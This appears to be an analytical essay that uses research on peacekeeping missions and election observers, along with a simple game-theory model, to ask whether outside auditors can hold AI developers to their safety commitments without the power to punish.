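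In an interview with Legatis (2011), in *Q&A*, Fortna said that peacekeeping works in four ways. One is that it makes war less attractive and peace more rewarding. Another is that it eases each side's fears about what the other intends. An observer can help ease those fears just by reporting accurately, but the rewards for peace must come from someone with resources.

Matanock and Lichtenheld (2022), in *How Does International Intervention Work to Secure Peace Settlements After Civil Conflicts?*, tested the role of such rewards in UN-led peacekeeping missions from 1989 to 2012. They separated two features that earlier studies had often combined: whether the Security Council had authorised a mission to use military coercion, and whether the mission used conditional incentives, meaning political, economic or legal benefits that outsiders give or withhold depending on whether a party complies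 with the peace process. No suitable data on these incentives existed, so Matanock and Lichtenheld collected their own.

A mission may have coercive authority, conditional incentives, both or neither, so treating the two features separately allows a more informative comparison. If missions work mainly by threatening force, those without coercive authority should do badly whatever else they offer, but if they work through incentives, coercive authority should matter much less.

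Matanock and Lichtenheld found that missions using incentives had a consistently lower risk of renewed conflict, whether or not they also had coercive authority. They also found that missions seldom used military coercion and did not need it to secure peace. These findings are the most direct statistical support for the idea that outsiders can hold parties to an agreement without force.

The result is still a correlation. Matanock and Lichtenheld controlled for the selection effects they could observe, but donors may prefer to promise money where they already expect the parties to comply. A mission without coercive authority may still have many armed soldiers, as traditional peacekeeping missions do, so the result shows that a mission can do without the authority to compel, but not that it can do without troops.

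The finding suggests that an auditor of AI developers needs no power to punish if others control something the developer wants and will act on the audit results. For example, a government agency could make a contract conditional on a favourable audit, or an insurer could charge more after an unfavourable one. Such bodies would have to believe the auditor, and the developer would have to believe that they will act. If nobody changes a decision because of an audit, the auditor is like a mission without conditional incentives, and Matanock and Lichtenheld's results give no reason to expect the auditor to succeed.

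### Verification clauses and carrying out an agreement

Negotiators evidently think that verification is useful. The Peace Accords Matrix, a database at Notre Dame, records what comprehensive peace agreements contain. Wall and Cortright counted provisions in the 29 agreements that it profiled when they wrote:

| Provision | Agreements |
|---|---|
| International or internal verification | 22 of 29 |
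| UN peacekeeping | 11 of 29 |
| Regional peacekeeping | 6 of 29 |

Even if no agreement provided for both kinds of peacekeeping, at least five must have provided for verification without peacekeepers. So former enemies are sometimes willing to rely on checks without an outside military presence. But we can't tell from the counts whether the parties to these agreements kept more of their promises. A simple comparison of agreements with and without verification would also have the usual selection problem.

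In a 1988 study, Paul Diehl compared six UN missions. By Di Salvatore and Ruggeri's account, he concluded that peacekeeping was more likely to succeed when it had the parties' consent, used neutral and lightly armed personnel, and took place on terrain where peacekeepers could separate the fighters and detect violations. The study can only suggest an explanation, because it covered six missions and did not compare them with places that had no peacekeepers. But the point about terrain carries over easily to AI companies, where a monitor's ability to detect violations depends on which models and records it can see.

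Verification also solves only part of the problem. Campbell and Di Salvatore (2023), in *Keeping or Building Peace?*, distinguish two obstacles that the peacekeeping literature had tended to combine. The first is fear. Neither side wants to disarm if the other may secretly keep its weapons, so a third party can help by checking that both disarm together. The second is that reforms are hard to carry out even when everyone feels safe. Leaders must give up some of the power or money they promised to share, and a government weakened by war may lack the staff and funds to carry out the reforms.

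Campbell and Di Salvatore argue that continued political dialogue, together with money and technical assistance, helps overcome this second obstacle, which troops do not remove. To test this, they measured how prominent such peacebuilding tasks were relative to security tasks in mission mandates from 1997 to 2017, and used a form of matching to compare levels of violence and political inclusion. They also studied three successive missions in Burundi. They report that a stronger focus on peacebuilding fosters what they call inclusive peace, in which violence falls and previously excluded groups gain a voice.

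Unlike most earlier research, the study includes special political missions, which are civilian, have no peacekeeping troops, and now outnumber peacekeeping operations. The study is therefore more relevant to auditing than studies of military missions alone. However, the UN may assign fewer security tasks when a country is already calm, so a mandate's share of peacebuilding tasks could partly reflect how difficult the case was.

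The same distinction applies to safety commitments. A developer may hold back from a costly safeguard because it suspects that rivals are cheating, and an auditor who can show that they aren't may persuade the developer to adopt it. But if the developer holds back because the safeguard would delay a profitable release, accurate information about its rivals won't reduce what it would lose from the delay.

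### Studies in which troop numbers matter

The strongest statistical evidence against peacekeeping without force comes from studies that count personnel instead of classifying missions. In *United Nations peacekeeping dynamics and the duration of post-civil conflict peace*, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) objected that earlier research had assessed only whether a mission was present, which is little help in designing one. Using detailed data on missions' composition, they found that civil war was less likely to recur as the number of UN troops rose. Other types of personnel did not have the same effect. They concluded that peacekeeping after a war works because soldiers who can defend the peace make the parties' promises credible.

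This contradicts the hopeful reading of Fortna's observer missions, and we can't dismiss it as a result about active battlefields, because it concerns countries where the war had already ended. Both findings could still be correct. Fortna asked whether peace lasts longer with an observer mission than with no mission, while Hultman and colleagues asked what happens as the number of each type of personnel grows. A small team of observers might achieve most of what observers can, so sending more would add little. The less encouraging explanation is that the UN sends small unarmed missions to places where the peace is fairly secure and keeps its large contingents for the dangerous ones.

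Their result is also compatible with Matanock and Lichtenheld's. A large force with no authority to coerce anyone may still reassure the parties by standing between them. If peacekeeping works this way, coercive mandates may be unnecessary even though soldiers are important. That would weaken the comparison with auditors, who could work under a similar non-coercive mandate but have no equivalent of the soldiers.

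Several other studies that support large deployments cover ongoing wars. In a 2014 article that Di Salvatore and Ruggeri summarise, Hultman and colleagues compared battlefield violence month by month and found that it fell when the UN deployed more troops, but not when it deployed more police or observers. Observers in such a war have no ceasefire to watch, so the finding provides little evidence about whether they can help to preserve one.

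Jacob Kathman and Michelle Benson, again with monthly data, studied how quickly continuing wars reach a negotiated end. The University at Buffalo's *Robust UN troop levels required to quickly bring civil wars to peaceful* (2019) reports their finding that forces of approximately 10,000 troops significantly improve the chances of a quick settlement, and that smaller forces are much less effective. They attribute this to a large force's ability to separate the combatants, assist with disarmament and keep information flowing between the sides. Mission size might also explain why Gilligan and Sergenti found no effect in continuing wars. They tested for the effect of a UN intervention, and the average mission may have been too small.

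Findings on continuing wars are mixed. Greig and Diehl (2005) found that peacekeeping made negotiations less likely, and made those that did occur less likely to produce a settlement. One possible reason is that the parties feel less pressure to resolve a conflict once peacekeepers have made it bearable. Benson similarly warns that peacekeepers can reduce the fighting but leave a low-level conflict that kills many people in the long run. She and Kathman found that sufficiently large forces avoid this outcome.

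The figure of 10,000 troops is therefore an estimate of what it takes to help end a war, not a minimum for monitoring a settled peace. The 2016 result on recurrence is the more serious challenge, because it concerns the same situation as Fortna's studies. In 2017, Di Salvatore and Ruggeri concluded from the existing research that missions were more likely to succeed when large contingents had robust mandates. Matanock and Lichtenheld's later work gives good reason to doubt that the mandate must be coercive, but it does not show that a mission could do as well without soldiers.

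## When monitoring alone can hold an agreement: the theory

Whether a monitor needs soldiers or money behind it depends on why the parties might break their agreement. Doyle and Sambanis draw this distinction. Some former enemies would each prefer to keep the peace if the other side did, but don't trust each other. Monitoring can help them because they mainly lack information. In deeper conflicts, a party would gain by cheating even if it were certain that the other side would comply, so someone has to make cheating less worthwhile.

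### An example with two developers

Suppose two AI developers have each promised to run expensive safety tests on new models before using them. Each decides whether to comply without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one developer's payoff, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival complies | Rival breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 10 | 0 |
| Developer breaks the promise | 8 or 14 | 5 |

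First, let the payoff for breaking the promise alone be 8. If the rival complies with probability p, complying is worth 10p on average and breaking is worth 8p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 3p. Complying is at least as good when

10p ≥ 5 + 3p, so p ≥ 5/7 (about 71%)

Both developers would prefer the top left cell of the table, where both comply and each gets 10. But if each thinks the other has only a 60% chance of complying, both will break their promises and get 5.

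A monitor can prevent this just by supplying information. Suppose each developer thinks its rival is equally likely to comply once reassured or to cheat regardless. An auditor then publishes a favourable report on both. If such reports are right 80% of the time, each developer should now put the other's chance of complying at 80%, which is enough for both to keep their promises. If they are right only 70% of the time, the chance is 70%, and both developers still break their promises even though the auditor is honest.

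Now let the payoff for breaking the promise alone be 14. Even a developer that is certain of its rival's compliance gets 14 by cheating and 10 by complying, so no belief about the rival will make it comply. Cheating has to carry an expected loss, which is the chance of detection times the loss that follows:

10 ≥ 14 − (chance of detection × loss), so chance of detection × loss ≥ 4

The loss must be at least 8 if the chance of detection is 50%, and at least 40 if it is 10%. A developer that expects its rival to cheat gets 5 by cheating too and nothing by complying, so deterring it takes a slightly larger expected loss. An expected loss of 5 makes complying worthwhile whatever the rival does.

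If the developers face the same choice repeatedly, the rival can impose the loss itself, without a government or a court. It can answer a reported breach by breaking its own promise, which lowers the first developer's payoff by 5 in each later round. Two rounds are enough to impose a loss of 8, and eight rounds a loss of 40. Monitoring alone can therefore hold an agreement even when the temptation is 14, as long as the developer cares about later rounds and the first breach does not decide the race.

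### The commitment problem and third-party guarantees

A commitment problem arises when a party would gain by breaking its promise later, so others do not believe the promise now. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) made the idea central to the study of war. Fearon asked why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve. Another is that they sometimes cannot bind themselves to a settlement that both prefer to war. A rising power may promise not to exploit its future strength, but its weaker neighbour knows that nothing will hold it to that promise later, and may choose to fight while it still can.

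A monitor can help with the first difficulty because it can supply a fact the parties lack. In the second, the parties may agree on all the facts, and even an accurate report of a later breach will not help a neighbour that is by then too weak to respond.

Powell (2006) shows that the kinds of commitment problem Fearon described share one basic mechanism, and he warns against using "commitment problem" as a catch-all label. In AI, too, saying that developers "cannot commit" explains little without also saying who would gain from breaking which promise, and why the others could not respond in time.

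Walter (1997) reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, but only 20% of civil wars did. The enemies in civil wars were often able to bargain. They held formal peace talks in 17 of the 41 wars she studied, and 94% of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire.

Walter argues that civil wars differ from wars between states because the two sides must disarm. After a war between states, each side keeps its army behind its own border and can fight again if the other cheats. After a civil war, the two sides must merge into one state with one army. Once disarmed, they can neither punish a violation nor survive an attack. Disarming in small steps only postpones the danger, because at some point each side becomes unable to defend itself, and its opponent can wait for that point. A side may reject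 even a plan that is 95% safe if the other 5% means annihilation.

Walter concludes that an outsider must guarantee the parties' safety during this period. The guarantee is credible only if the outsider has its own interest in keeping its word, has enough force to punish whichever side cheats and is willing to use it, and can show its resolve visibly, for example by stationing troops where an attack would involve them. In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA refused to start demobilising until a UN force of 12,000 was in place. Walter adds that no guarantee will end a war that the combatants still want to fight.

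She reports that talks always succeeded when a third party agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. The pattern is striking, but it comes from at most 17 sets of negotiations, and outsiders may prefer to guarantee agreements that already look likely to hold. El Salvador, where a mission without coercive authority succeeded, also fits her argument poorly. The article *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* addresses whether forceful guarantees are necessary.

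Developers that make safety commitments usually resemble Walter's states more than her rebels. A company that adds a safeguard keeps its engineers, chips and models, and can drop the safeguard if a rival cheats. It does not need a guarantor to survive, so Walter's case for armed guarantees mostly does not apply. But if a rival could gain a permanent lead by cheating for a few months, the company that complied would be in much the same position as a disarmed faction.

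### How peacekeepers work without force

*Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) explains how unarmed or lightly armed peacekeepers can stop much larger armies from fighting again. It covers wars between states, where ceasefires depend on reciprocity. Each side holds its fire as long as the other does, and responds in kind if attacked. For this to work, peace must be worth more than a surprise attack, each side must expect to detect cheating in time, and accidents must not set off a chain of retaliation. Peacekeepers can help with all three conditions. The table lists how they do so and adds who must respond for each method to have an effect.

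| What peacekeepers do | Who has to respond |
|---|---|
| Get in the way of an attack and notice preparations for it | The threatened side |
| Draw international attention to violations | Outside governments, donors or public opinion |
| Establish who started an incident | The parties, and outsiders if the violator is to pay a price |
| Give each side a chance to show good intentions by accepting them | The other side |
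| Settle local skirmishes and accidents | Local commanders |
| Investigate formal complaints | The parties' leaders |

Publicity is the only one of these mechanisms that depends entirely on outsiders. A violator that would lose no aid, trade or diplomatic support has little reason to fear a report, and Fortna notes that publicity works best on states that need outside help. Publicity is also the mechanism closest to the conditional incentives that Matanock and Lichtenheld found effective.

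The parties to a conflict can do part of the referee's job themselves, since the victim of an attack seldom needs a monitor to detect it. But both sides will claim that the other started it, and an investigation can distinguish aggression from legitimate retaliation. In AI, a breach may stay hidden, so the referee would have to discover it as well as assign blame.

Consent can also reassure the other side. A state that plans to attack again will be less willing to accept an intrusive mission than one that wants peace, so accepting or expelling a mission reveals something about a state's intentions. This is true only if the mission would make cheating harder or riskier. A developer that admits a lenient auditor with little access reveals almost nothing, because a developer that planned to cheat would do the same.

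Fortna thinks peacekeepers' most important contribution may be controlling accidents. When troops stray over a line or a local commander attacks without orders, the other side feels it must respond. Peacekeepers can bring the commanders together and restore the ceasefire without either side losing face. A formal complaint also gives a leader an alternative to ignoring the incident or retaliating. An auditor could help in a similar way when a developer misses a required test by mistake and a competitor hears rumours of it. If the auditor quickly confirms that the developer made an error and has fixed it, the competitor has less reason to relax its own safeguards.

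Fortna acknowledges that none of this stops a party determined to attack. Peacekeepers make war less likely at the margin, which is most useful when the parties are nearly indifferent between complying and cheating, or might return to war by mistake.

### Whether the monitor must be neutral

All of these mechanisms except the physical barrier require people to believe the monitor. Kydd (2003) argued in *Which Side Are You On?* that, for one common task, people have more reason to believe a mediator who favors their side than a neutral one. Mediators often urge one side to make a concession because the other side will otherwise fight. A mediator who cares only about peace would give this warning whether or not it was true, since concessions make peace more likely, so the warning carries no information. A mediator who shares the first side's preferences would not ask it to give something up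 needlessly, so that side can believe the warning.

Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, sent word to Argentina's ruling general that the British would fight for the Falkland Islands. This was true, but the general did not believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks while Russia was warning Serbia to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and Serbia accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges a counterargument that by then Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and that the invasion threat mattered little.

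An auditor vouches for a developer's conduct rather than extracting concessions. Kydd analysed this task separately in *The Honest Broker* (2005) and reached nearly the reverse conclusion. His model has the same structure as the example with two developers, and his formula gives the same threshold of 5/7 for the example's payoffs. He adds a mediator who knows something about each side and may lie about it.

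Suppose an auditor values joint compliance at 1 and joint cheating at 0. If it also assigns a value of 0 to one developer exploiting the other, it loses nothing by vouching for a likely cheat and might gain, so it will vouch for everyone, and nobody should believe it. Now suppose the auditor counts one-sided cheating as a loss of 2.5. If it thinks one developer will comply with probability r, and the other will comply once reassured, vouching for both is worth r − 2.5(1 − r). That is positive only when r is above 5/7, so a favourable report from this auditor indicates that it thinks the first developer is likely to comply.

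Kydd calls such a mediator "exploitation averse", meaning it would rather see the agreement collapse than see either side keep it while the other cheats. A mediator biased towards one side can tell that side the truth about the other, but has reason to lie to the other side about its favourite. In the version published in the *American Political Science Review*, Kydd (2006) adds that a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for honesty can be honest despite a limited amount of bias or indifference. In the 2005 draft, this works because the parties never again hire a mediator who vouched for a side that cheated. This incentive to be honest is weaker if the company under review hires the monitor.

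Kydd's two results and the UN's distinction between neutrality and impartiality both suggest that an auditor need not prefer one developer to another but must care whether they keep the agreement. Nobody should believe an auditor whose main aim is to keep every developer taking part.

Some of the disagreement over Kydd's first result is about definitions. For Kydd in 2003, an unbiased mediator was indifferent to the terms of the settlement. For Rauchhaus, in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), an impartial mediator preferred an outcome between the two settlements on offer. His model and his data on disputes both indicated that impartial mediators generally do better. Kydd accepted that the two results need not conflict. The statistical evidence is also mixed. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues found support for Kydd's bias argument in disputes from 1816 to 2001,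 but also identified ways for unbiased mediators to become credible. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* found that mediation attempts between 1989 and 2005 were more likely to produce agreement when the mediators' biases balanced each other. A panel of auditors with different sympathies might work similarly.

Another reply concerns the mediator's sources rather than the mediator's motives. Kydd had assumed that the mediator already knows something the parties do not. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, asked what happens if everything the mediator knows comes from the parties. If the mediator can credibly pass on what they say, each side has the same reason to bluff to the mediator as to its enemy. If the mediator cannot, the parties may speak frankly, but neither learns anything useful about the other. Fey and Ramsay proved that no mediator, biased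 or not, can escape this dilemma without an independent source of information. They also reanalysed data on 688 disputes between states and found that mediation of this kind had no significant effect without such a source.

I think this is the more important result for auditing. An auditor that relies on interviews and questionnaires is in the same position as Fey and Ramsay's mediator, however independent it is. Test logs and direct access to models are different because they are harder for a developer to fake than a verbal or written claim.

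Oestman and Wilson (2023), in *The Effect of Biased Peacekeepers on Building Trust*, tested monitoring in a laboratory with 144 participants. Two groups first competed for money. Members of one group could then send money to members of the other. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the recipients chose how much to return. Half the time, some of the returned money was lost by accident, so a selfish recipient could blame a low return on an accident. In some sessions, a computerised monitor truthfully reported whether there had been an accident. In others, it gave false reports half the time, always to the recipient's advantage. The remaining sessions had no monitor.

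Recipients returned a significantly larger share with the biased monitor than with no monitor. They returned even more with the honest monitor, but that increase was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Senders also seemed to trust more with an honest monitor than with a biased one, though the difference in the average amount sent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The monitor could not punish anyone and the players changed partners every round, so reporting alone appears to have influenced some people. But they played for less than an hour and earned $17.53 on average, so the results are weak evidence of how a company behaves when billions of dollars are at stake.

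### What the models leave out

The two-developer example assumes that everybody can tell a breach when they see one. When a commitment is vague, an auditor will sometimes condemn a developer that complied. Suppose the auditor wrongly does so with probability f and catches a real breach with probability q. When the temptation is 14, the condition for compliance becomes

(q − f) × loss ≥ 4

When the auditor had a 50% chance of catching a violation (q) and raised no false alarms, a loss of 8 was enough to deter cheating. If the chance of a false alarm (f) is 30%, the loss must be 20. If the auditor is as likely to accuse a developer that complies as one that cheats, no penalty will deter cheating.

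Better instruments cannot fully solve this, because the parties must also decide how much doubt to accept. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate, rather than figures from technical experts. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

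Adding developers makes trust harder to sustain. Suppose that a single violation spoils the benefits of compliance for everyone else, and that each rival independently has a 90% chance of complying. With three rivals, the chance that all of them comply is 73%, just above the threshold of 5/7 (about 71%). With four, it falls to 66%, and the developer breaks its promise unless each rival is at least about 92% likely to comply. Retaliation also becomes harder to target, because a developer that drops its safeguards to punish one violator also hurts the companies that complied.

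Reciprocity fails altogether if a breach cannot be undone. A ceasefire monitor who sees tanks gathering gives the other side time to prepare. But Daley points out that if a monitoring system detects a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it "provides information, not a warning". A large enough lead might also be permanent. The payoff for cheating could then be far above 14, and the leading developer might not want an agreement at all. Daley thinks verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

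Finally, the payoffs in the table are the developers' own, although much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. If both developers earned 12 by skipping the tests and 10 by doing them, neither would want the agreement, and a monitor who reassured each about the other would achieve nothing. Even an agreement that both developers want and keep can be too weak to protect the public. Retaliation can also leave the public worse off, because when one developer punishes another by dropping its own safety tests, the public faces two untested models instead of one.

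## Field evidence on election observers

Election observers watch a vote and report on it but cannot compel the people who run it, like the outside assessors that AI developers have begun to admit. Observers are easier to study than peacekeepers, whom nobody will send to countries at random. An observer mission can visit only some of a country's polling stations, and researchers can sometimes choose those stations at random. If conduct at the observed stations then differs from conduct at the others by more than chance would explain, the observers caused the difference.

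### Who observes elections and with what powers

The UN seldom observes elections. When it issued the policy directive *UN Electoral Assistance* (2013) in January 2013, it had not done so since a vote in Fiji in 2001. Observation requires a mandate from the Security Council or the General Assembly, and Wilson (2025), in *States and territories that received United Nations electoral assistance*, still describes it as "extremely rare". Since 1992 the UN has more often supported observers from other bodies, as it explains in *UN Support to International Election Observation* (2024).

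Most of the evidence concerns the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), the European Union, non-governmental organisations such as the Carter Center, and domestic groups. The major international observers share a declaration of principles, which 22 organisations initially endorsed at the UN in 2005, according to the ACE Project's *International Election Observation*.

The terms for these roles cause confusion, as the UN Secretary-General complained in a 1991 report. The table shows how they usually differ, though usage varies, especially for "verification".

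| Role | What the mission does | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Gathers information, often at about 10% of polling stations, and publishes an assessment | Report it |
| Verification | Also checks matters such as the voter rolls and follows up complaints | Ask the authorities to correct it |
| Supervision | Approves each phase of the election | Hold up the election until the authorities correct it |

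The UN last supervised a vote in 1999, in East Timor. An auditor would be a supervisor in this sense if it could block the release of an AI model until the developer fixed a problem. The reviewers under Anthropic's policy are closer to observers because they cannot stop a release.

### Armenia and Indonesia

Outside the established democracies, international observers attended 161 of the 215 elections between 1990 and 2006 in which a leader or governing party lost power. This doesn't prove that observers help the opposition, because governments may be more likely to invite them to elections that are already close. The political scientist Susan Hyde avoided this problem by comparing polling stations within a single election.

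*The Observer Effect in International Politics* (Hyde, 2011) studied Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which incumbent Robert Kocharian's camp committed widespread fraud. The OSCE sent 233 observers to the first round. Its staff gave each team a list of polling stations, chosen to cover the whole country without overlap. The staff had no data to predict how each station would vote, so Hyde treated the assignment as if it were random, even though the stations were not drawn by lot. This makes the study a natural experiment.

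Kocharian averaged about 54% of the vote at unobserved stations and 48% at observed ones. Observers visited about 42% of the stations, so a six-point difference there would have lowered his national share by roughly 2.5 points. His official result was 49.48%, just short of the majority he needed to win outright, so the observers may well have forced him into the second round, which he won.

The effect also seems to have lasted at least the two weeks between the rounds. At stations without observers in the second round, Kocharian did about four points worse where observers had been present in the first. Local officials may have expected the observers to come back.

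The assignment was not perfectly balanced. Observers reached 70% of the stations in the capital but only 28% in one rural region, so some of the gap could reflect local politics. When Hyde adjusted for urban location and for closeness to Nagorno-Karabakh, where Kocharian came from, the gap shrank only slightly, to 5.5 points. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* raises a different objection, that observers might have affected the vote without reducing fraud. For example, voters may feel safer supporting the opposition when a foreigner is in the room. That would still be an effect of being watched, but it would be weaker evidence that observers deter cheating.

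Working with the Carter Center, Hyde randomly assigned observers in the second round of Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, in which few people expected fraud. In the 19 areas she analysed, she assigned 414 villages and neighbourhoods to receive observers and left 1,408 as a comparison group. Because of transport problems and the size of the areas, the teams reached only 94 of the 414.

Villages that observers could reach easily might vote differently from remote ones, so she compared all the assigned villages with all the others, whether or not observers had arrived. Assignment raised the number of votes for the incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, by about 6.5%. Assigned villages were only about 21 percentage points more likely than the others to receive a visit, so the effect of a visit itself must have been around five times as large. Hyde estimates it at 32%, or about 446 extra votes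 in an average village.

Megawati, the incumbent, got more votes where observers were present, which was a surprise because observers had hurt the incumbent in Armenia. Her opponent, who won the election, got about as many votes with observers as without them. Hyde suggests that some polling stations were closing illegally early, before everyone had voted. Observers often hinted that they might return for the closing, so officials kept to the official hours, and Megawati's less enthusiastic supporters had time to vote. Hyde proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the effect itself. If it is right, being watched can improve compliance with routine rules even where nobody is trying to cheat.

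### Fraud that moves to unobserved places

A party that cannot cheat in one place may cheat in another. To find out how often this happens, Ichino and Schündeln ran an experiment during Ghana's 2008 voter registration (*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*). The electoral commission had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly two million. Some of the excess came from people who had lost their cards and registered again, but the two main parties also accused each other of transporting supporters to register illegally.

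Ichino and Schündeln randomly chose 13 constituencies to receive domestic observers and 26 to receive none. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas for unannounced visits. They could therefore compare observed areas both with their unobserved neighbours and with areas in constituencies that had no observers.

Registration had grown by about 26% on average since 2004. The table shows how much less it grew in the 13 constituencies with observers than in those without. A neighbour here means another electoral area within 5 km.

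| Electoral area | Growth in registration, compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observed, with no observed neighbour | 7.6 percentage points lower |
| Observed, with one observed neighbour | 5.9 points lower |
| Unobserved, with no observed neighbour | 4.1 points lower |
| Unobserved, with one observed neighbour | 1.4 points lower |

The observers discouraged suspicious registrations in the areas they visited and apparently, to some extent, in the rest of the constituency, although the evidence for this wider effect is weaker (p = 0.086). But each observed neighbour added about 2.7 points to an area's registration growth, as party agents seem to have driven some of their supporters to the next registration centre. By the same estimates, registration in an unobserved area with two observed neighbours would have grown slightly faster than if no observers had come to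 the constituency.

Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers still prevented about 4,600 registrations overall in the 13 constituencies. If the effect had been the same everywhere, the same coverage across Ghana would have prevented about 87,000. That is more than the final margin of under 50,000 votes in the presidential election, but only about 7% of the 1.2 million unexpected registrations.

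*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, by Golden, Kramon and colleagues, describes a larger experiment on election day in Ghana in 2012. The researchers randomly assigned 1,000 domestic observers to cover 30%, 50% or 80% of the sampled polling stations in each constituency. They measured fraud using counts of ballots and voters rather than observers' opinions. They flagged a station if, for example, the box held more ballots than the number of people known to have voted, or if more people had voted than were registered.

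Fraud was about 60% less likely at observed polling stations. If parties had just moved the fraud elsewhere, it should have risen sharply at unobserved stations in constituencies with many observers. On one measure, more votes cast than registered voters, fraud at those stations rose by only 13%.

That average combines very different local results. In constituencies that one party dominated, fraud moved to unobserved stations on a large scale, while in competitive ones it fell even at stations without observers. The team suggests that a dominant party has the local contacts and information to move fraud quickly. *Electoral fraud or violence*, an article on the same experiment, reports that activists in competitive areas instead moved violence to stations without observers, which takes less organisation than moving fraud.

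The AI counterpart would be a developer that behaves well with the models an auditor tests and shifts its riskier conduct to systems that no outsider tests.

### A warning that someone will check the results

*Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (Callen and Long, 2015) tested a form of monitoring closer to an audit in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. After the vote, staff at each polling centre recorded the totals on a form. Officials then spent about a month adding up the forms at provincial centres, where a well-connected candidate could have votes added. Callen and Long's team photographed the forms before this process and compared them with the figures published afterwards. The two sets of numbers would be identical in a clean election, but they differed at 78% of the locations checked.

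The experiment tested whether a warning would reduce this fraud. At 238 randomly chosen polling centres out of 471, the manager received a letter explaining that someone would photograph the forms and compare the totals.

| Outcome | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or damage to election materials by candidates' representatives | 18.9% | 8.1% |
| Average votes for a politically powerful candidate at a polling location | about 21 | about 15 |
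| Share of polling locations where candidates connected to the counting officials had enough votes to rank among the winners | 49.7% | 38.2% |

The photographs also showed less tampering with connected candidates' totals where the manager had received a letter. The size of that effect is uncertain (between 9 and 17 votes per location) because forms were missing at different rates in the two groups.

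Callen and Long found no sign that the fraud moved to nearby polling centres. When another centre within a kilometre had received a letter, connected candidates lost about seven more votes. Perhaps this kind of fraud is harder to move because it depends on particular officials. But the study covered mainly one stage of the election, and The American Prospect quoted a Slate report that candidates had turned to other forms of cheating.

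The letter threatened no punishment, but the officials knew that exposure could hurt them. A separate complaints commission, with UN backing, cancelled about a quarter of all ballots in that election, and 30 seats changed hands as a result. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of publicity alone than about the effect of raising the chance of detection where somebody else can already impose a loss. The method may be the most useful feature for auditing. The monitors needed a copy of the original record from before anyone had a chance to change it, but they did not need to be present throughout or to trust anyone's account of the count.

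### Manipulation before election day

A government can also respond to observers by rigging the election months before the vote. It can restrict the media, keep opponents off the ballot or pressure judges, and observers at polling stations will not see any of this.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* summarises research by the political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno. They argue that monitors help to detect fraud on election day but are losing their impact in some countries, because governments turn to earlier manipulation that observers are less likely to criticise. They add that many of these methods harm governance more insidiously than ballot stuffing did. A court that has learned to obey the government, for example, continues to do so after the election. One of their examples is Armenia, where the OSCE condemned the 2003 elections that Hyde studied and the government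 relied more on early manipulation in the next elections.

If they are right, observers could succeed in every experiment described above and still leave a country worse governed. This may also help explain why cross-country studies are less encouraging than the experiments. Callen, Gibson and colleagues note in *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* that observer missions have had no consistent effect on electoral malpractice. An experiment that compares polling stations on the same day will miss any cheating that affects all of them equally.

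Observers may not be the reason a government attacks the courts and the press. It might have done so without them, and reputable observers may be more likely to go where this is already happening. Subtle manipulation is harder than stuffing ballot boxes, so observers who force a government to use it have at least made cheating harder. Observers have also adapted. If governments had simply learned to evade them, critical reports should have disappeared as observation spread, but they did not. Ichino and Schündeln recommend sending more observers to registration and other early stages, where their experiment found that even a small number had an effect.

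These replies make it hard to believe that observation usually does more harm than good. It is still a problem, though, that monitors tend to check what they can see and that the people they watch know what that is.

### Lenient observers and friendly ones

A government that doesn't want to change its conduct can look for a more favorable assessment, and even serious observers sometimes provide one. Kelley, in *Election Observers and Their Biases*, used case studies and a global dataset to show that international monitors' assessments are sometimes more political than they are meant to be. Some leniency is easy to understand. When a country holds its first competitive election after a long war, holding it at all seems like an achievement, and a harsh report might appear to dismiss that.

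Observers at the same election can also reach opposite conclusions, and the government can then quote whichever report it likes. In *The Good, the Bad*, a paper for the democracy organisation International IDEA, Kelley describes Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election. The Commonwealth Secretariat and the Electoral Institute of South Africa were highly critical, the West African bloc ECOWAS praised the election, and the Southern African Development Community took a position in between.

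Some governments invite low-quality observer groups that can be relied on to approve flawed elections. Researchers call these groups "zombie monitors". In *Zombies Ahead*, Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) collected data on observer groups from 2000 to 2020 and found that the number of organisations doing high-quality work has levelled off, while the number of low-quality ones has kept growing. A country was more likely to host the low-quality kind if it had ties to autocratic powers that promote them or belonged to a regional organisation of authoritarian states.

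Russia's efforts involved two observer groups. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, began sending observers to elections that the OSCE was also watching, and gained a reputation for praising fraudulent ones. In 2003 a Russian non-governmental organisation appeared with almost the same name as the Commonwealth's observer mission. It claimed to have no connection with the Commonwealth, but its reports were almost identical to the mission's. A government that the OSCE had criticised could then cite approval from both an intergovernmental body and one that claimed to be independent.

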